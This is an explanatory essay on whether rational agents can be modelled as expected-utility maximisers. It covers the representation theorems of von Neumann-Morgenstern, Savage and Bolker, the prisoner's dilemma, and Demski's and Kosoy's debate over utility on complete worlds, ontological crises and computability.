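# Can rational agents be modelled as simple utility maximisers?

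## What does it mean to say that an agent maximises utility?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices ought to fit its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a firm, a state or a machine. Game theory studies cases where each agent's outcome also depends on what other agents do. Both fields usually model a rational agent as having a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The agent chooses the action that leads to the highest number, or to the highest number on average when it is unsure what the outcome will be.

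The idea began with gambling. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal valued a gamble at its average payout in money. Buchak's *Decision Theory* describes a problem with this rule, which arises for a gamble that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on without end. Each prize adds 50 cents to the average, so the average is infinite, yet few people would pay more than a modest sum to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people should average the satisfaction that money brings, and that satisfaction grows as the logarithm of a person's wealth, so each extra dollar adds less. The gamble then has a finite value. But Bernoulli used the same function for everybody and applied it only to money.

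Economists long treated utility as an amount of pleasure that determined preference, so a person preferred whichever option gave more. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure such amounts, and that social scientists should study only which option a person ranks higher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, this made preference the basic notion. Theorists later reintroduced numerical utility, but they derived it from preferences.

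### From rankings to numbers

A preference relation describes how an agent compares options by its own standards. A ≽ B means that the agent considers A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B. The relation is a ranking in the ordinary sense if it satisfies two axioms. Completeness requires that for any A and B, at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds. Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

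If there are finitely many options and the relation obeys both axioms, we can rank the options from worst to best, with ties sharing a place, and number the places. These numbers form an ordinal utility function, meaning that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. A relation that violates either axiom has no such numbering. In this thin sense, an agent that maximises utility simply never chooses an option when it ranks another available option higher.

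Averaging ordinal utilities is meaningless because only their order matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two coin tosses. One leads to options with utilities 2 and 4, and the other to options with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But raising the 5 to a 10 keeps the options in the same order and raises the second toss's average to 5, so the second toss now looks better.

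To compare risky options, then, we need to know how far apart their outcomes are in utility, as well as how they rank. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), showed how to derive these distances from preferences alone, by adding lotteries to the things an agent ranks. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability.

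Suppose you are choosing a holiday. Amsterdam is worse than Bangkok, and Bangkok is worse than Cardiff. Now imagine a lottery that sends you to Cardiff with some probability and otherwise to Amsterdam. If the chance of Cardiff is tiny you would rather have Bangkok for certain, and if it is close to 1 you would rather have the lottery. Somewhere in between you are indifferent. Say that this happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok then sits three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Give Amsterdam the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1, and Bangkok gets

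1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75.

The end points were arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Each new number is four times the old one plus one. Such numbers are cardinal utilities, and any two cardinal functions for the same preferences are related by u′ = au + b, with a greater than 0. Mathematicians call this change a positive linear transformation. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, and von Neumann and Morgenstern used heat as an analogy for utility. At first people could only judge that one body felt warmer than another, and the numerical scale came later, along with the theory of heat.

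The method only requires people to say which of two things they would rather have, so they don't have to look inward and estimate how strong a preference is. In Von Neumann and Morgenstern's example, a person likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than milk. If this person prefers a cup of coffee to a glass that has an even chance of holding tea or milk, then the utility of coffee is more than halfway up from that of milk to that of tea.

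But it does not let us compare utility between people. You and I may both rank the three holidays in this order, and both be indifferent between Bangkok and the same lottery. Even so, I may love the idea of Cardiff while you merely find it the least bad of the three. Our preferences don't determine whether sending me to Cardiff and you to Bangkok would produce more total utility than the reverse.

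### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The holiday example assumed that you value a lottery at its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced this assumption with axioms about preferences, now usually stated as four. Let A, B and C be lotteries (a sure outcome counts as a lottery with one prize), and write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

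- Completeness: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which B ~ pA + (1 − p)C.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

The theorem is that preferences over the lotteries on a finite set of outcomes obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that, for all lotteries L and M, L ≽ M exactly when L's expected utility is at least as high as M's. This u is unique up to positive linear transformation. Results like this, which derive a quantity the agent can be described as maximising from axioms on its preferences, are called representation theorems.

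The holiday example shows why this works. Suppose a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of Bangkok and a 1/2 chance of Amsterdam. Continuity implies that Bangkok is as good as some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, here one with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. Independence lets us replace Bangkok with that lottery without changing how good the whole is. The result is a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam, and 3/8 is the expected utility of the original lottery, since 1/2 × 0.75 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.375. The same substitution reduces any lottery to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. Independence implies that the agent prefers whichever of two such reduced lotteries has the larger chance of the best outcome, and transitivity implies that the agent has the same preference between the original lotteries.

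Continuity implies that you would accept some small probability of death for the sake of $10. Many people say they would not, yet they would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which carries such a risk. Independence rests on the fact that a lottery yields only one of its prizes. A prize that you win therefore cannot be improved or spoiled by one that you did not win, whereas bread may be worth more if you also have butter. That reasoning is attractive in the abstract, but it does not account for people who mind the risk itself.

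Von Neumann and Morgenstern recognised that a person might enjoy or hate gambling itself, apart from the prizes. They thought that nobody could state such a "utility of gambling" without contradiction at the level of their axioms because, as they acknowledged, they had in effect defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". Their theorem therefore proves that there is a quantity that agents with orderly enough preferences can be described as averaging, not that agents ought to average a quantity they already had, such as Bernoulli's satisfaction.

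Their lotteries also come with stated probabilities, unlike most choices. In 1954 Leonard Savage addressed this by distinguishing states, outcomes and acts. States are the ways the world might be that the agent does not control, such as rain or no rain. Outcomes are what the agent cares about, such as a comfortable or a miserable stroll. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Going out without an umbrella, for example, leads to a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains, while taking the umbrella leads to a fairly comfortable stroll either way. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts obey his axioms, they fix a single probability function P over states and a utility function u over outcomes (again up to positive linear transformation), and the agent ranks each act f by the sum of P(s) × u(f(s)) over all states s. Suppose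 the very comfortable stroll has utility 10, the miserable one 0 and the fairly comfortable one 6. If r is the agent's probability of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − r) and taking it has 6, so the agent should leave it whenever r is below 0.4. An agent's preferences among bets can reveal its beliefs. Someone who would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails must think heads more likely.

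### Is utility in the agent's mind?

Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI Safety* that an agent that obeys the four axioms behaves "as if" it were maximising the expectation of a utility function. People disagree about how seriously to take the "as if". On one reading, the utility function is only a convenient summary of the agent's preferences, and the agent need not calculate anything, just as a thrown ball does not calculate its parabola. On the realist reading, utility is a quantity in the agent's mind, something like strength of desire, that helps to explain the agent's preferences. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that economists typically take the first view and philosophers the second. Functionalism is one of the positions in between. As Buchak explains, functionalists think that utility is psychologically real and is defined partly by its role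 in producing preferences.

The readings differ over what a rational agent has to do. If utility only summarises preferences, "maximise expected utility" can only mean that your preferences should fit some utility function or other. If utility is real, it can mean something more demanding, that you should do what best serves the desires you actually have. An agent could meet the first requirement without meeting the second. Suppose a man's desires all favour Cardiff, but out of some confusion he ranks Amsterdam first, and does so consistently across all lotteries. Some utility function fits his preferences exactly, but it doesn't reflect his desires.

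The realist holds that strength of desire exists before any preference between lotteries, and so must explain why a rational agent should rank lotteries by their average strength of desire and not also care, say, about the worst that could happen. The theorem cannot justify this ranking, because its utility function is constructed to fit the averaging rule. Showing that this function and strength of desire are the same would take a further argument. Okasha concludes that the mental reading is better for describing how agents behave, but that a theory of how they ought to choose needs the behavioural one. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, goes further and argues that even those who want everyday psychological explanations of choice should read the preferences in these models behaviourally.

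### Several maximisers at once

So far the agent has faced only chance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared such an agent to Robinson Crusoe, alone with a stock of goods and a set of wants. Crusoe controls everything that affects his result except things like the weather, which he can handle using probabilities. A trader in a market cannot treat other people like the weather, because they are also making choices and trying to anticipate the trader's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called the trader's situation "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems" rather than a maximum problem, and they developed game theory to address it.

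The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each other. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses what it calls the canonical payoffs, with the row player's number first:

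| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting gets you 5 instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting gets you 1 instead of 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so it is called the dominant strategy. It is also better however likely you think the other player is to cooperate. If that probability is q, the expected value of cooperating is 3q and that of defecting is 5q + (1 − q), which is larger by q + 1. So two utility maximisers both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

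Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other available outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. Every outcome except mutual defection is Pareto efficient, including the two in which only one player defects, because any other outcome is worse for the player who gets 5. Flood and Dresher thought that their game counted against treating Nash equilibria as the natural solutions of games. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not always defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), John Nash replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round, which is a different game from a hundred rounds in a row.

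### The simple utility maximiser

People who model an agent as a utility maximiser tend to assume much more than the axioms require. We call an agent that fits all of these assumptions a simple utility maximiser. It maximises the expectation of one known utility function of its own, defined on complete worlds. An agent could meet some of these five conditions without meeting the rest.

Utility is assigned to whole worlds, although the theorem allows outcomes of any kind. An outcome could be a holiday in Cardiff, for example, but the holiday may come with rain or bad news from home, and you care about those too. The obvious remedy is to describe outcomes in more detail. On Buchak's account, Savage's outcomes already include everything the agent cares about. Levine defines utility on complete trajectories, which record every state of the world, every observation and every action from start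 to finish. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, describes a strict version called "reductive utility" in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. A world is then a physical configuration of the universe, and utility is a computable function of it, so a full description of the world leaves no uncertainty about how good it is. Richard Jeffrey's rival theory assigns values to events, such as rain in Cardiff, and does not need whole worlds.

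The completeness axiom says that one ranking covers every pair of options. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves conceded that one may doubt whether a person can always say which of two things they prefer. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness is almost guaranteed, because a person who has to choose will choose something. If a preference is a judgement, a person may not have one about every pair, such as whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to be sixty. The best-known defence of axioms like this one is that an agent who breaks them can fall into a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own preferences.

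A simple utility maximiser chooses by its own utility function and considers other agents' utilities only as evidence of what those agents will do. This doesn't imply that rational agents are selfish, as people often assume, because an agent's own ranking of outcomes can be about anything, including other people's welfare. Two aid workers might care nothing for themselves and each be devoted to a different famine district. If the numbers in the table measure how well each district does in its own worker's eyes, both workers will defect and both districts will suffer. The dilemma needs players who pursue different goals, but those goals don't have to be selfish.

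Concern for the other player can remove the dilemma by changing the players' utilities. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) models a player who adds to their own payoff the other's payoff multiplied by some weight α. If the table lists sums of money and both players have this concern, then cooperating against a cooperator is worth 3 + 3α and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when α exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5α and defecting is worth 1 + α, so cooperating is better when α exceeds 1/4. Cooperation therefore dominates when α exceeds 2/3, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Each player still maximises their own utility function, which now gives weight to the other's money.

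The simple model assumes that the agent knows its own utility function. In the umbrella example, the agent was unsure whether it would rain but knew how much a dry stroll was worth. The argument for defection likewise assumes that players know their own payoffs, though they need not know each other's. The representation theorems do not guarantee this knowledge. A function may fit your preferences perfectly while remaining, in Buchak's word, "opaque" to you. An observer cannot simply infer it from your behaviour either because, as Levine points out, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. A woman who carries an umbrella on a sunny day may dread getting wet, or may have misread the forecast. Savage avoids this problem only by using preferences among all conceivable acts, including many that nobody could perform, and by assuming that an outcome is worth the same to the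 agent in every state.

The agent uses its utility function to rank outcomes, such as holidays or whole worlds, but does not evaluate the function itself. Many people trace this part of the model to David Hume, who held that a person can be unreasonable in choosing poor means to an end, but not in desiring the end. Levine, by contrast, describes human beings as choosing and revising their goals, unlike thermostats or chess engines. A smoker, for example, might wish that cigarettes held no appeal. The model can treat the craving as a fact about the world and rank a world without it higher. But it cannot represent the thought that the ranking the smoker uses to compare those worlds might itself be a bad one to have.

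## Must utility be a function of complete descriptions of the world?

A simple utility maximiser assigns a utility to every complete description of the world. In April 2020 Abram Demski argued, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, that a rational agent need not do so. He was criticising the strict form of the assumption, which he named reductive utility. He could not recall anyone setting it out in print and worried that he might be attacking a straw man, but one reader, Ben Pace, replied that he had held the view, and another, Daniel Filan, had found it "very tempting" until he read the alternative.

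Demski called his case orthodox because it keeps most of Bayesian decision theory. A Bayesian agent has probabilities, revises them on new evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected value. Demski accepts this and disputes only where the expected values come from. The usual account starts with a value for each complete world. To work out how good rain in Cardiff tomorrow would be, you average the values of all the worlds in which it rains, weighted by their probabilities. Demski thinks you can have a value for the rain without having one for any of those worlds, as long as your values for different events are consistent with each other. He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function even approximately, and easier to believe that they "have expectations on propositions".

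### The three tenets of reductive utility

On the reductive view, the universe consists of some basic stuff, such as quarks or strings. The basic facts about this stuff, such as where each particle is and how it is moving, are logically independent of one another and together settle everything else. A world is one way of filling in the complete list of basic facts, and an agent's beliefs are about which world is actual. This view appeals to anyone who thinks tables and people are arrangements of the basic stuff. Demski calls it the "view from nowhere", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He lets the reductionist add a few other facts, such as where in the universe the agent is.

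The second tenet is that utility is a function of worlds. Its main attraction is that it lets agents care about things they never observe. In standard reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent by contrast maximises a reward signal it receives. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) defines utility on sequences of perceptions, and concedes that this is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than the family and friends themselves.

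Demski objects to complete worlds because they contain far more detail than anyone can imagine. Alex Mennen replied, in the discussion under *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, that you can understand the function x² without imagining each real number, and can have a function on worlds without imagining each world. Savage's more modest answer was to apply his axioms to "small worlds" that include only what matters to the decision at hand, such as whether to break another egg into an omelette. But an agent that does this must be able to enlarge a small world that turns out to omit something important, and must keep its values consistent across small worlds. Demski thinks the small-worlds approach, with these requirements, is already close to his own proposal.

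The last tenet is that the utility function is computable. We can represent a world as an infinite string of 0s and 1s, each recording whether some basic fact is false or true. The function is computable if a single program can take any world's string and a margin of error ε, stop after finitely many steps, and print a number within ε of that world's utility. This requirement seems mild, because an agent has to use its utility function. If a computer could simulate a brain, it is hard to see how a person could have a utility function that no computer could evaluate.

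John Wentworth objected that people constantly pursue goals they cannot evaluate. A general cannot calculate the probability of winning the war from everything he knows, but he can tell that some actions make victory more likely. You can pick up a $100 note without working out what you will spend it on. Demski agreed that people reason like this, but thought the reductionist could reply that rough judgements depend on an ability to evaluate fully specified worlds. Similarly, the program AlphaGo uses rough estimates of how good an unfinished game of Go is, but it learned to make them from feedback that required something able to evaluate a finished game.

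### When physics changes

People cared about beauty long before anyone had heard of quarks. But if worlds are lists of facts about quarks and you care about beauty, your utility function has to include a procedure that uses those facts to identify beautiful things. If you care about consciousness, it also needs a procedure for identifying consciousness.

The difficulty grows when an agent changes its mind about what the world is made of. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that believes in classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists.

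De Blanc also suggested a way to adapt a utility function to a new model of the world. Suppose an agent thinks that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's method assigns each new square a probability distribution over the old ones, chosen so that each model predicts the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. The agent values each new square at the expected utility of the old squares it maps to. In the best of ten runs, a computer search mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as one would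 hope. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and takes too much computation for large ones.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, agrees with Demski that the problem of ontology is real, but she does not think solving it requires giving up utility functions. Her first suggestion was to define utility in the same terms as the agent's values. If I care about people, my utility function includes a model of what a person is, perhaps with fuzzy boundaries. When I learn physics, I get a more detailed account of how people and everything else behave, but my utility function does not change.

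Demski doubted that human values fit any one set of terms. Someone might value beautiful things whether or not anyone sees them, and it is unclear what kind of object that value is about. Or someone might want to reconcile the values of classical economics, where only individuals' pleasures count, with those of a hippie who talks about good and bad energy. The two views share few concepts, so combining them takes philosophical work, which may never produce a fixed list of things to care about. Kosoy answered that a theory of ideal agents need not cover this. In her view, human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and she would model the change as a fact about people, not as a consequence of rationality.

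Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* offers a more ambitious solution, in which utility depends on which computations the universe runs. For instance, an agent that wants diamonds cares about simulations of the physics it uses to define diamonds. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations are running under a given hypothesis, whether that hypothesis describes the universe in terms of atoms or quantum fields. The agent's utility function can therefore keep the same domain whichever physics turns out to be right.

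According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), the universe runs a computation if its physical history is compatible with only one answer. For example, it runs 7 × 9 if somebody types it into a working calculator or lays out 63 things in seven rows of nine. To use this definition, an agent has to treat the answer as open until something settles it. With ordinary probabilities, nearly every computation would count as always running, so Kosoy's agents use a set of probability distributions instead. She explained in the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that such an agent calculates each action's expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set, and picks the action for which this is highest.

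Under Kosoy and Appel's original theory, roughly speaking, the more computations the universe runs, the better an agent must consider it. Kosoy considers this the strongest objection to the theory. Suppose an agent cares only about its own experiences, and the only two it can have are being in a red room and being in a green room. It may prefer either room, but it must rank having both experiences at least as high as having one, and having one at least as high as having neither. So nothing can be worse for it than death, however awful the rooms. People can easily imagine fates worse than death, and when a reader asked how the theory could then describe people, Kosoy answered that she did not know. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives new definitions that remove the requirement.

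The problem of ontology is a good reason not to define utility on physical configurations, but a weaker reason to do without a utility function, because there are proposals for keeping one when the agent's theory of physics changes. De Blanc translates the function into the terms of the new theory, and Kosoy defines it on something that doesn't depend on the theory.

### Why a computable utility function must be continuous

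Demski also objects that computability rules out some simple preferences. When the program computes a world's utility to within ε, it stops after finitely many steps, so it reads no digits beyond the nth, for some n. Any other world with the same first n digits would give the same output. That output is within ε of both worlds' utilities, so the two utilities differ by at most 2ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, worlds that agree on a long enough initial stretch of digits must have close utilities, which is a form of continuity.

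Many utility functions pass this test. Suppose each digit records whether a day is good, and a good first day is worth 1/2, a good second day 1/4, and so on. The days after the nth are together worth at most 1/2ⁿ, so a program that reads only the first n digits can calculate the utility to within 1/2ⁿ.

The procrastination paradox gives a utility function that fails the test. You have a button that you can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whenever you do it, and never pressing it is worth −10. Delaying the press by a day therefore does not lower your utility, but delaying it forever does. We can write each world as a sequence, with 0 for each day without a press and 1 for the day you press, so 0001000... is a world in which you press on the fourth day.

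An obvious program reads along the string and prints 10 when it finds a 1, but on the all-zero string it runs for ever. A more sophisticated program would fail too. If one could give answers to within 1, it would eventually stop on the all-zero string and print a number between −11 and −9. By then it would have read only finitely many digits, say none beyond the first thousand. Given a thousand 0s followed by a 1, it would read the same digits and print the same number, but the right answer is 10.

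The gamble that troubled Bernoulli has a similar structure if utility is proportional to money. Its prize doubles with each tail before the first head, so even after a long run of tails, the size of the prize is still undetermined and has no upper limit.

A reductionist can welcome these results, since excluding the preferences also excludes the paradoxes. But some ordinary hopes resemble the preference about the button. Someone may want a disease to disappear eventually, and not mind whether that takes one century or a thousand. The conflict with computability arises only if the agent thinks the world might never end. If the agent knew that the world would end on day 10,000, a program could read 10,000 digits and stop.

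### Does a theory of rationality need such preferences?

One reply is that Demski chose an awkward way of describing worlds. In a comment on *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, zulupineapple pointed out that if only the button matters, we need just two worlds, one with a press and one without. Demski answered that an agent sees what happens each day, not whether the button is ever pressed. The agent may also care how pleasant each day is, which two worlds cannot represent. He had considered adding a digit to the front of the string, 1 if you ever press the button and 0 if you don't, so that a program could read that digit and stop. But this scheme also allows a string with a 1 followed only by 0s, in which you press the button but on no particular day.

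Another reply is to require something weaker than computability. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses a condition on which a program need only produce estimates that never go down and that approach the right answer in the limit. The utility function in the button example meets this condition. The program starts with −10 and changes to 10 if it finds a 1. In the world where you never press, its estimate is right from the start, although running the program never shows that the estimate is final. The opposite preference, for never pressing, would need estimates that never go up. Mennen suggested allowing any estimates that converge, but was not convinced that anyone should accept such utility functions.

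Kosoy objects that discontinuous utility functions, besides being uncomputable, may leave an agent with no best plan. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal plan exists if the utility function is continuous, and give an example of a discontinuous one for which no plan is optimal. In their example, an agent receives a reward only the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. Acting at step 2 earns 1/2 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Acting one step later always earns more, but an agent that never acts earns nothing.

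In Demski's own example, pressing the button on the first day is a good plan. For cases where waiting gives a better result, he proposed that an agent should aim for a bounded loss instead of the best possible result. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent that acts at step 100 gets within 0.01 of anything it could have achieved. The lack of a best plan therefore doesn't show that the preference is irrational, though it makes it harder to say what a rational agent with that preference should do.

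Kosoy also asks why anyone needs uncomputable utilities. She distrusts generalising for its own sake, and points out that theorists do not yet thoroughly understand rational agents with computable utilities. Demski includes them because he wants to allow every preference that a rational agent could have, so as not to exclude any that people do have. He admits that he has only an intuition that this will lead to a better theory.

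### What is left of the argument

Pace later said he could not recall why computability mattered to the case. Demski explained that he had included it in the reductive view because he wanted to make several points at once, and that the result was "a false dichotomy for illustration". One point was that beliefs can be about events without being defined in terms of worlds, and that utility can attach directly to events in the same way. Another was that preferences like the one about the button no longer look strange when utility attaches directly to events.

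The claim that utility can attach directly to events does not depend on the claim about computability. The problem with quarks and beauty arises even for agents whose preferences a program could compute, and an agent that values events directly can value a beautiful landscape before it knows what landscapes are made of. It does need probabilities for events, so that it can weigh the different ways an event might happen, but most Bayesians would grant it those. The claim about computability is much weaker on its own, because anyone who wants to allow the preference about the button can relax the computability requirement and still assign utility to worlds, and anyone who shares Kosoy's doubts about that preference has no reason to change anything.

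None of this proves that a rational agent cannot have a utility function on complete worlds. Demski told zulupineapple that he had shown only that one specific view has an alternative, plausibly a more useful one. He illustrated the alternative with Richard Jeffrey's theory, as axiomatised by Ethan Bolker. His own position rests more on logical induction, in which an agent may revise its expectations in any way that does not make them too easy to exploit with bets. Kosoy thinks Jeffrey's theory offers at best a hint of a solution to the problem of ontology. To complete it, someone would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events and how observations change the values it gives them, and then prove that the resulting theory gives useful guidance about what to do. She takes Demski to believe that logical induction can achieve this, but thinks he has not shown it.

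## Can preferences be defined on events instead of worlds?

Richard Jeffrey's theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) assigns values to events. An event, or proposition, is anything the agent can think about that may be true or false, such as rain tomorrow or the agent's own decision to stay at home. Jeffrey treated Savage's states, outcomes and acts all as events, so an agent can have both a probability and a value, which he called desirability, for each of them.

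### Jeffrey's equation

Suppose you are thinking of having a picnic on Saturday. If you have it, you think there is a 0.7 chance of dry weather and a 0.3 chance of rain. A dry picnic is worth 10 to you and a wet one −5. The desirability of having the picnic is then

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5.

In general, take an event p and divide it into finitely many ways in which it could be true, p₁, p₂ and so on, so that exactly one of them holds if p does. Jeffrey's equation is

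Des(p) = Des(p₁) × P(p₁ | p) + Des(p₂) × P(p₂ | p) + …,

where P(p₁ | p) is the probability of p₁ given p.

This looks like the usual formula for expected utility, but the −5 for a wet picnic is itself an average, not the utility of a final outcome. Perhaps two thirds of wet picnics involve drizzle, worth −2, and one third involve a downpour, worth −11. You could divide the downpour further, and you never have to reach a complete world. You could also start with the picnic as a whole. If you feel sure that it is worth 5.5 and that a dry one is worth 10, you can work out that a wet one must be worth −5. The equation doesn't make any of these values more basic than the rest.

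In the discussion under *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Alex Mennen thought that defining preferences on events poorly matched how people think. When he judges an action, he considers what might happen, how likely it is and how good it would be. Demski replied that Jeffrey's theory allows this, since you can divide an event into pieces, estimate the value and probability of each piece, and combine them. When Ben Pace pictured playing a video game or practising the piano, he found no separate step of evaluation after forming the picture.

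The probabilities in Jeffrey's equation depend on the event you are evaluating, which matters when an act affects what happens next. Suppose a smoker values a long life at 100 and a short one at 20, and smoking adds 5 to either. If the states of the world are a long life and a short life, smoking gives a better outcome in both, so Savage's theory seems to recommend it. But suppose the chance of a long life is 0.6 for those who smoke and 0.9 for those who quit. By Jeffrey's equation, smoking is worth 0.6 × 105 + 0.4 × 25 = 73 and quitting is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage's theory requires states whose probabilities do not depend on the act. To use it, the smoker would have to redescribe the states, for instance as ways a body might react to smoke, whereas Jeffrey's theory works with the original description.

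This has its own drawback. Imagine that smoking is harmless, but that a gene causes both early death and the urge to smoke. Smoking would still be evidence of an early death, so quitting could have the higher desirability even though it would not lengthen anyone's life. Under evidential decision theory, agents should choose the act with the highest desirability, even in cases like this. Causal decision theory replaces the conditional probabilities with ones that reflect only what the act causes. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online essay defending Jeffrey's theory, treats the theory as a way of representing beliefs and desires that is compatible with either rule. Mennen suspected that Jeffrey's theory builds in the evidential rule, but Demski pointed out that James Joyce, a prominent defender of causal decision theory, admires Jeffrey's framework.

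### Bolker's theorem

Savage had derived both utilities and probabilities from preferences. The mathematician Ethan Bolker did the same for Jeffrey's theory, and he stated and interpreted the result in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

The theorem requires the events to form a Boolean algebra, which means that if p and q are events, so are "p and q", "p or q" and "not p". The algebra must be complete, meaning that for any collection of events, even an infinite one, there is a strongest event that they all imply and a weakest event that implies them all. (This is unrelated to the completeness axiom for preferences.) It must also be atomless, meaning that every possible event divides into more specific possible events. A world would be an event that couldn't be divided further, so Bolker's algebra contains no worlds.

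According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can always divide an event further by specifying how some coin would land. Demski's reason for thinking so is that people can always add detail to a situation they imagine. For example, they can learn about atoms and add them to their picture of a table without changing the rest of it.

The agent ranks every event in the algebra except the impossible one. This ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must obey two further axioms.

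- Averaging: if p and q cannot both be true and you prefer q to p, then "p or q" ranks between them. If you are indifferent between p and q, "p or q" is as good as each.
- Impartiality: suppose that p and q cannot both be true and that you are indifferent between them. If you are also indifferent between "p or r" and "q or r" for some r that is incompatible with both and not equally good, then you are indifferent between them for every such r.

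Averaging, a weak relative of the independence axiom, is easy to accept. If you would rather go to Cardiff than to Amsterdam, the news that you are going to one or the other should be less welcome than the news that you are going to Cardiff, and more welcome than the news that you are going to Amsterdam. But Bolker notes in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that Averaging alone gives too little structure, and that Impartiality supplies the rest.

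The Impartiality axiom works as a test of whether two events are equally probable. Let p and q both have desirability 0, and let r have desirability 10 and probability 0.1. If p has probability 0.1, then "p or r" has desirability 5, because p and r are equally likely. If q has probability 0.4, then "q or r" has desirability 2, because q is four times as likely as r. You are indifferent between "p or r" and "q or r" only if p and q are equally probable, and the axiom requires the result to be the same for every choice of r. Jeffrey wrote that "the axiom is there because we need it", and admitted that it is less compelling than Averaging.

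Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences meet all these conditions, then there is a probability function and a desirability function, related by Jeffrey's equation, such that the agent ranks p at least as high as q exactly when Des(p) ≥ Des(q).

### Why the numbers are not unique

Unlike Savage's axioms, Bolker's do not fix a single probability function. Two agents with the same preferences can even disagree about which of two events is more likely, such as sun or rain tomorrow.

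| | Probability of sun | Desirability of sun | Probability of rain | Desirability of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.4 | 3 | 0.6 | −2 |
| Ben | 0.7 | 1.71 | 0.3 | −4 |

Anna expects rain and mildly dislikes it, while Ben expects sun but would hate rain. For both of them, probability times desirability is 1.2 for sun and −1.2 for rain. We can get Ben's numbers for any other event by multiplying Anna's probability for it by 1 + d/4, where d is the desirability she gives it, and dividing d by the same amount. Ben's numbers obey Jeffrey's equation and rank all events as Anna's do, provided that she gives every event a desirability above −4. We therefore cannot tell Anna from Ben by their preferences between events.

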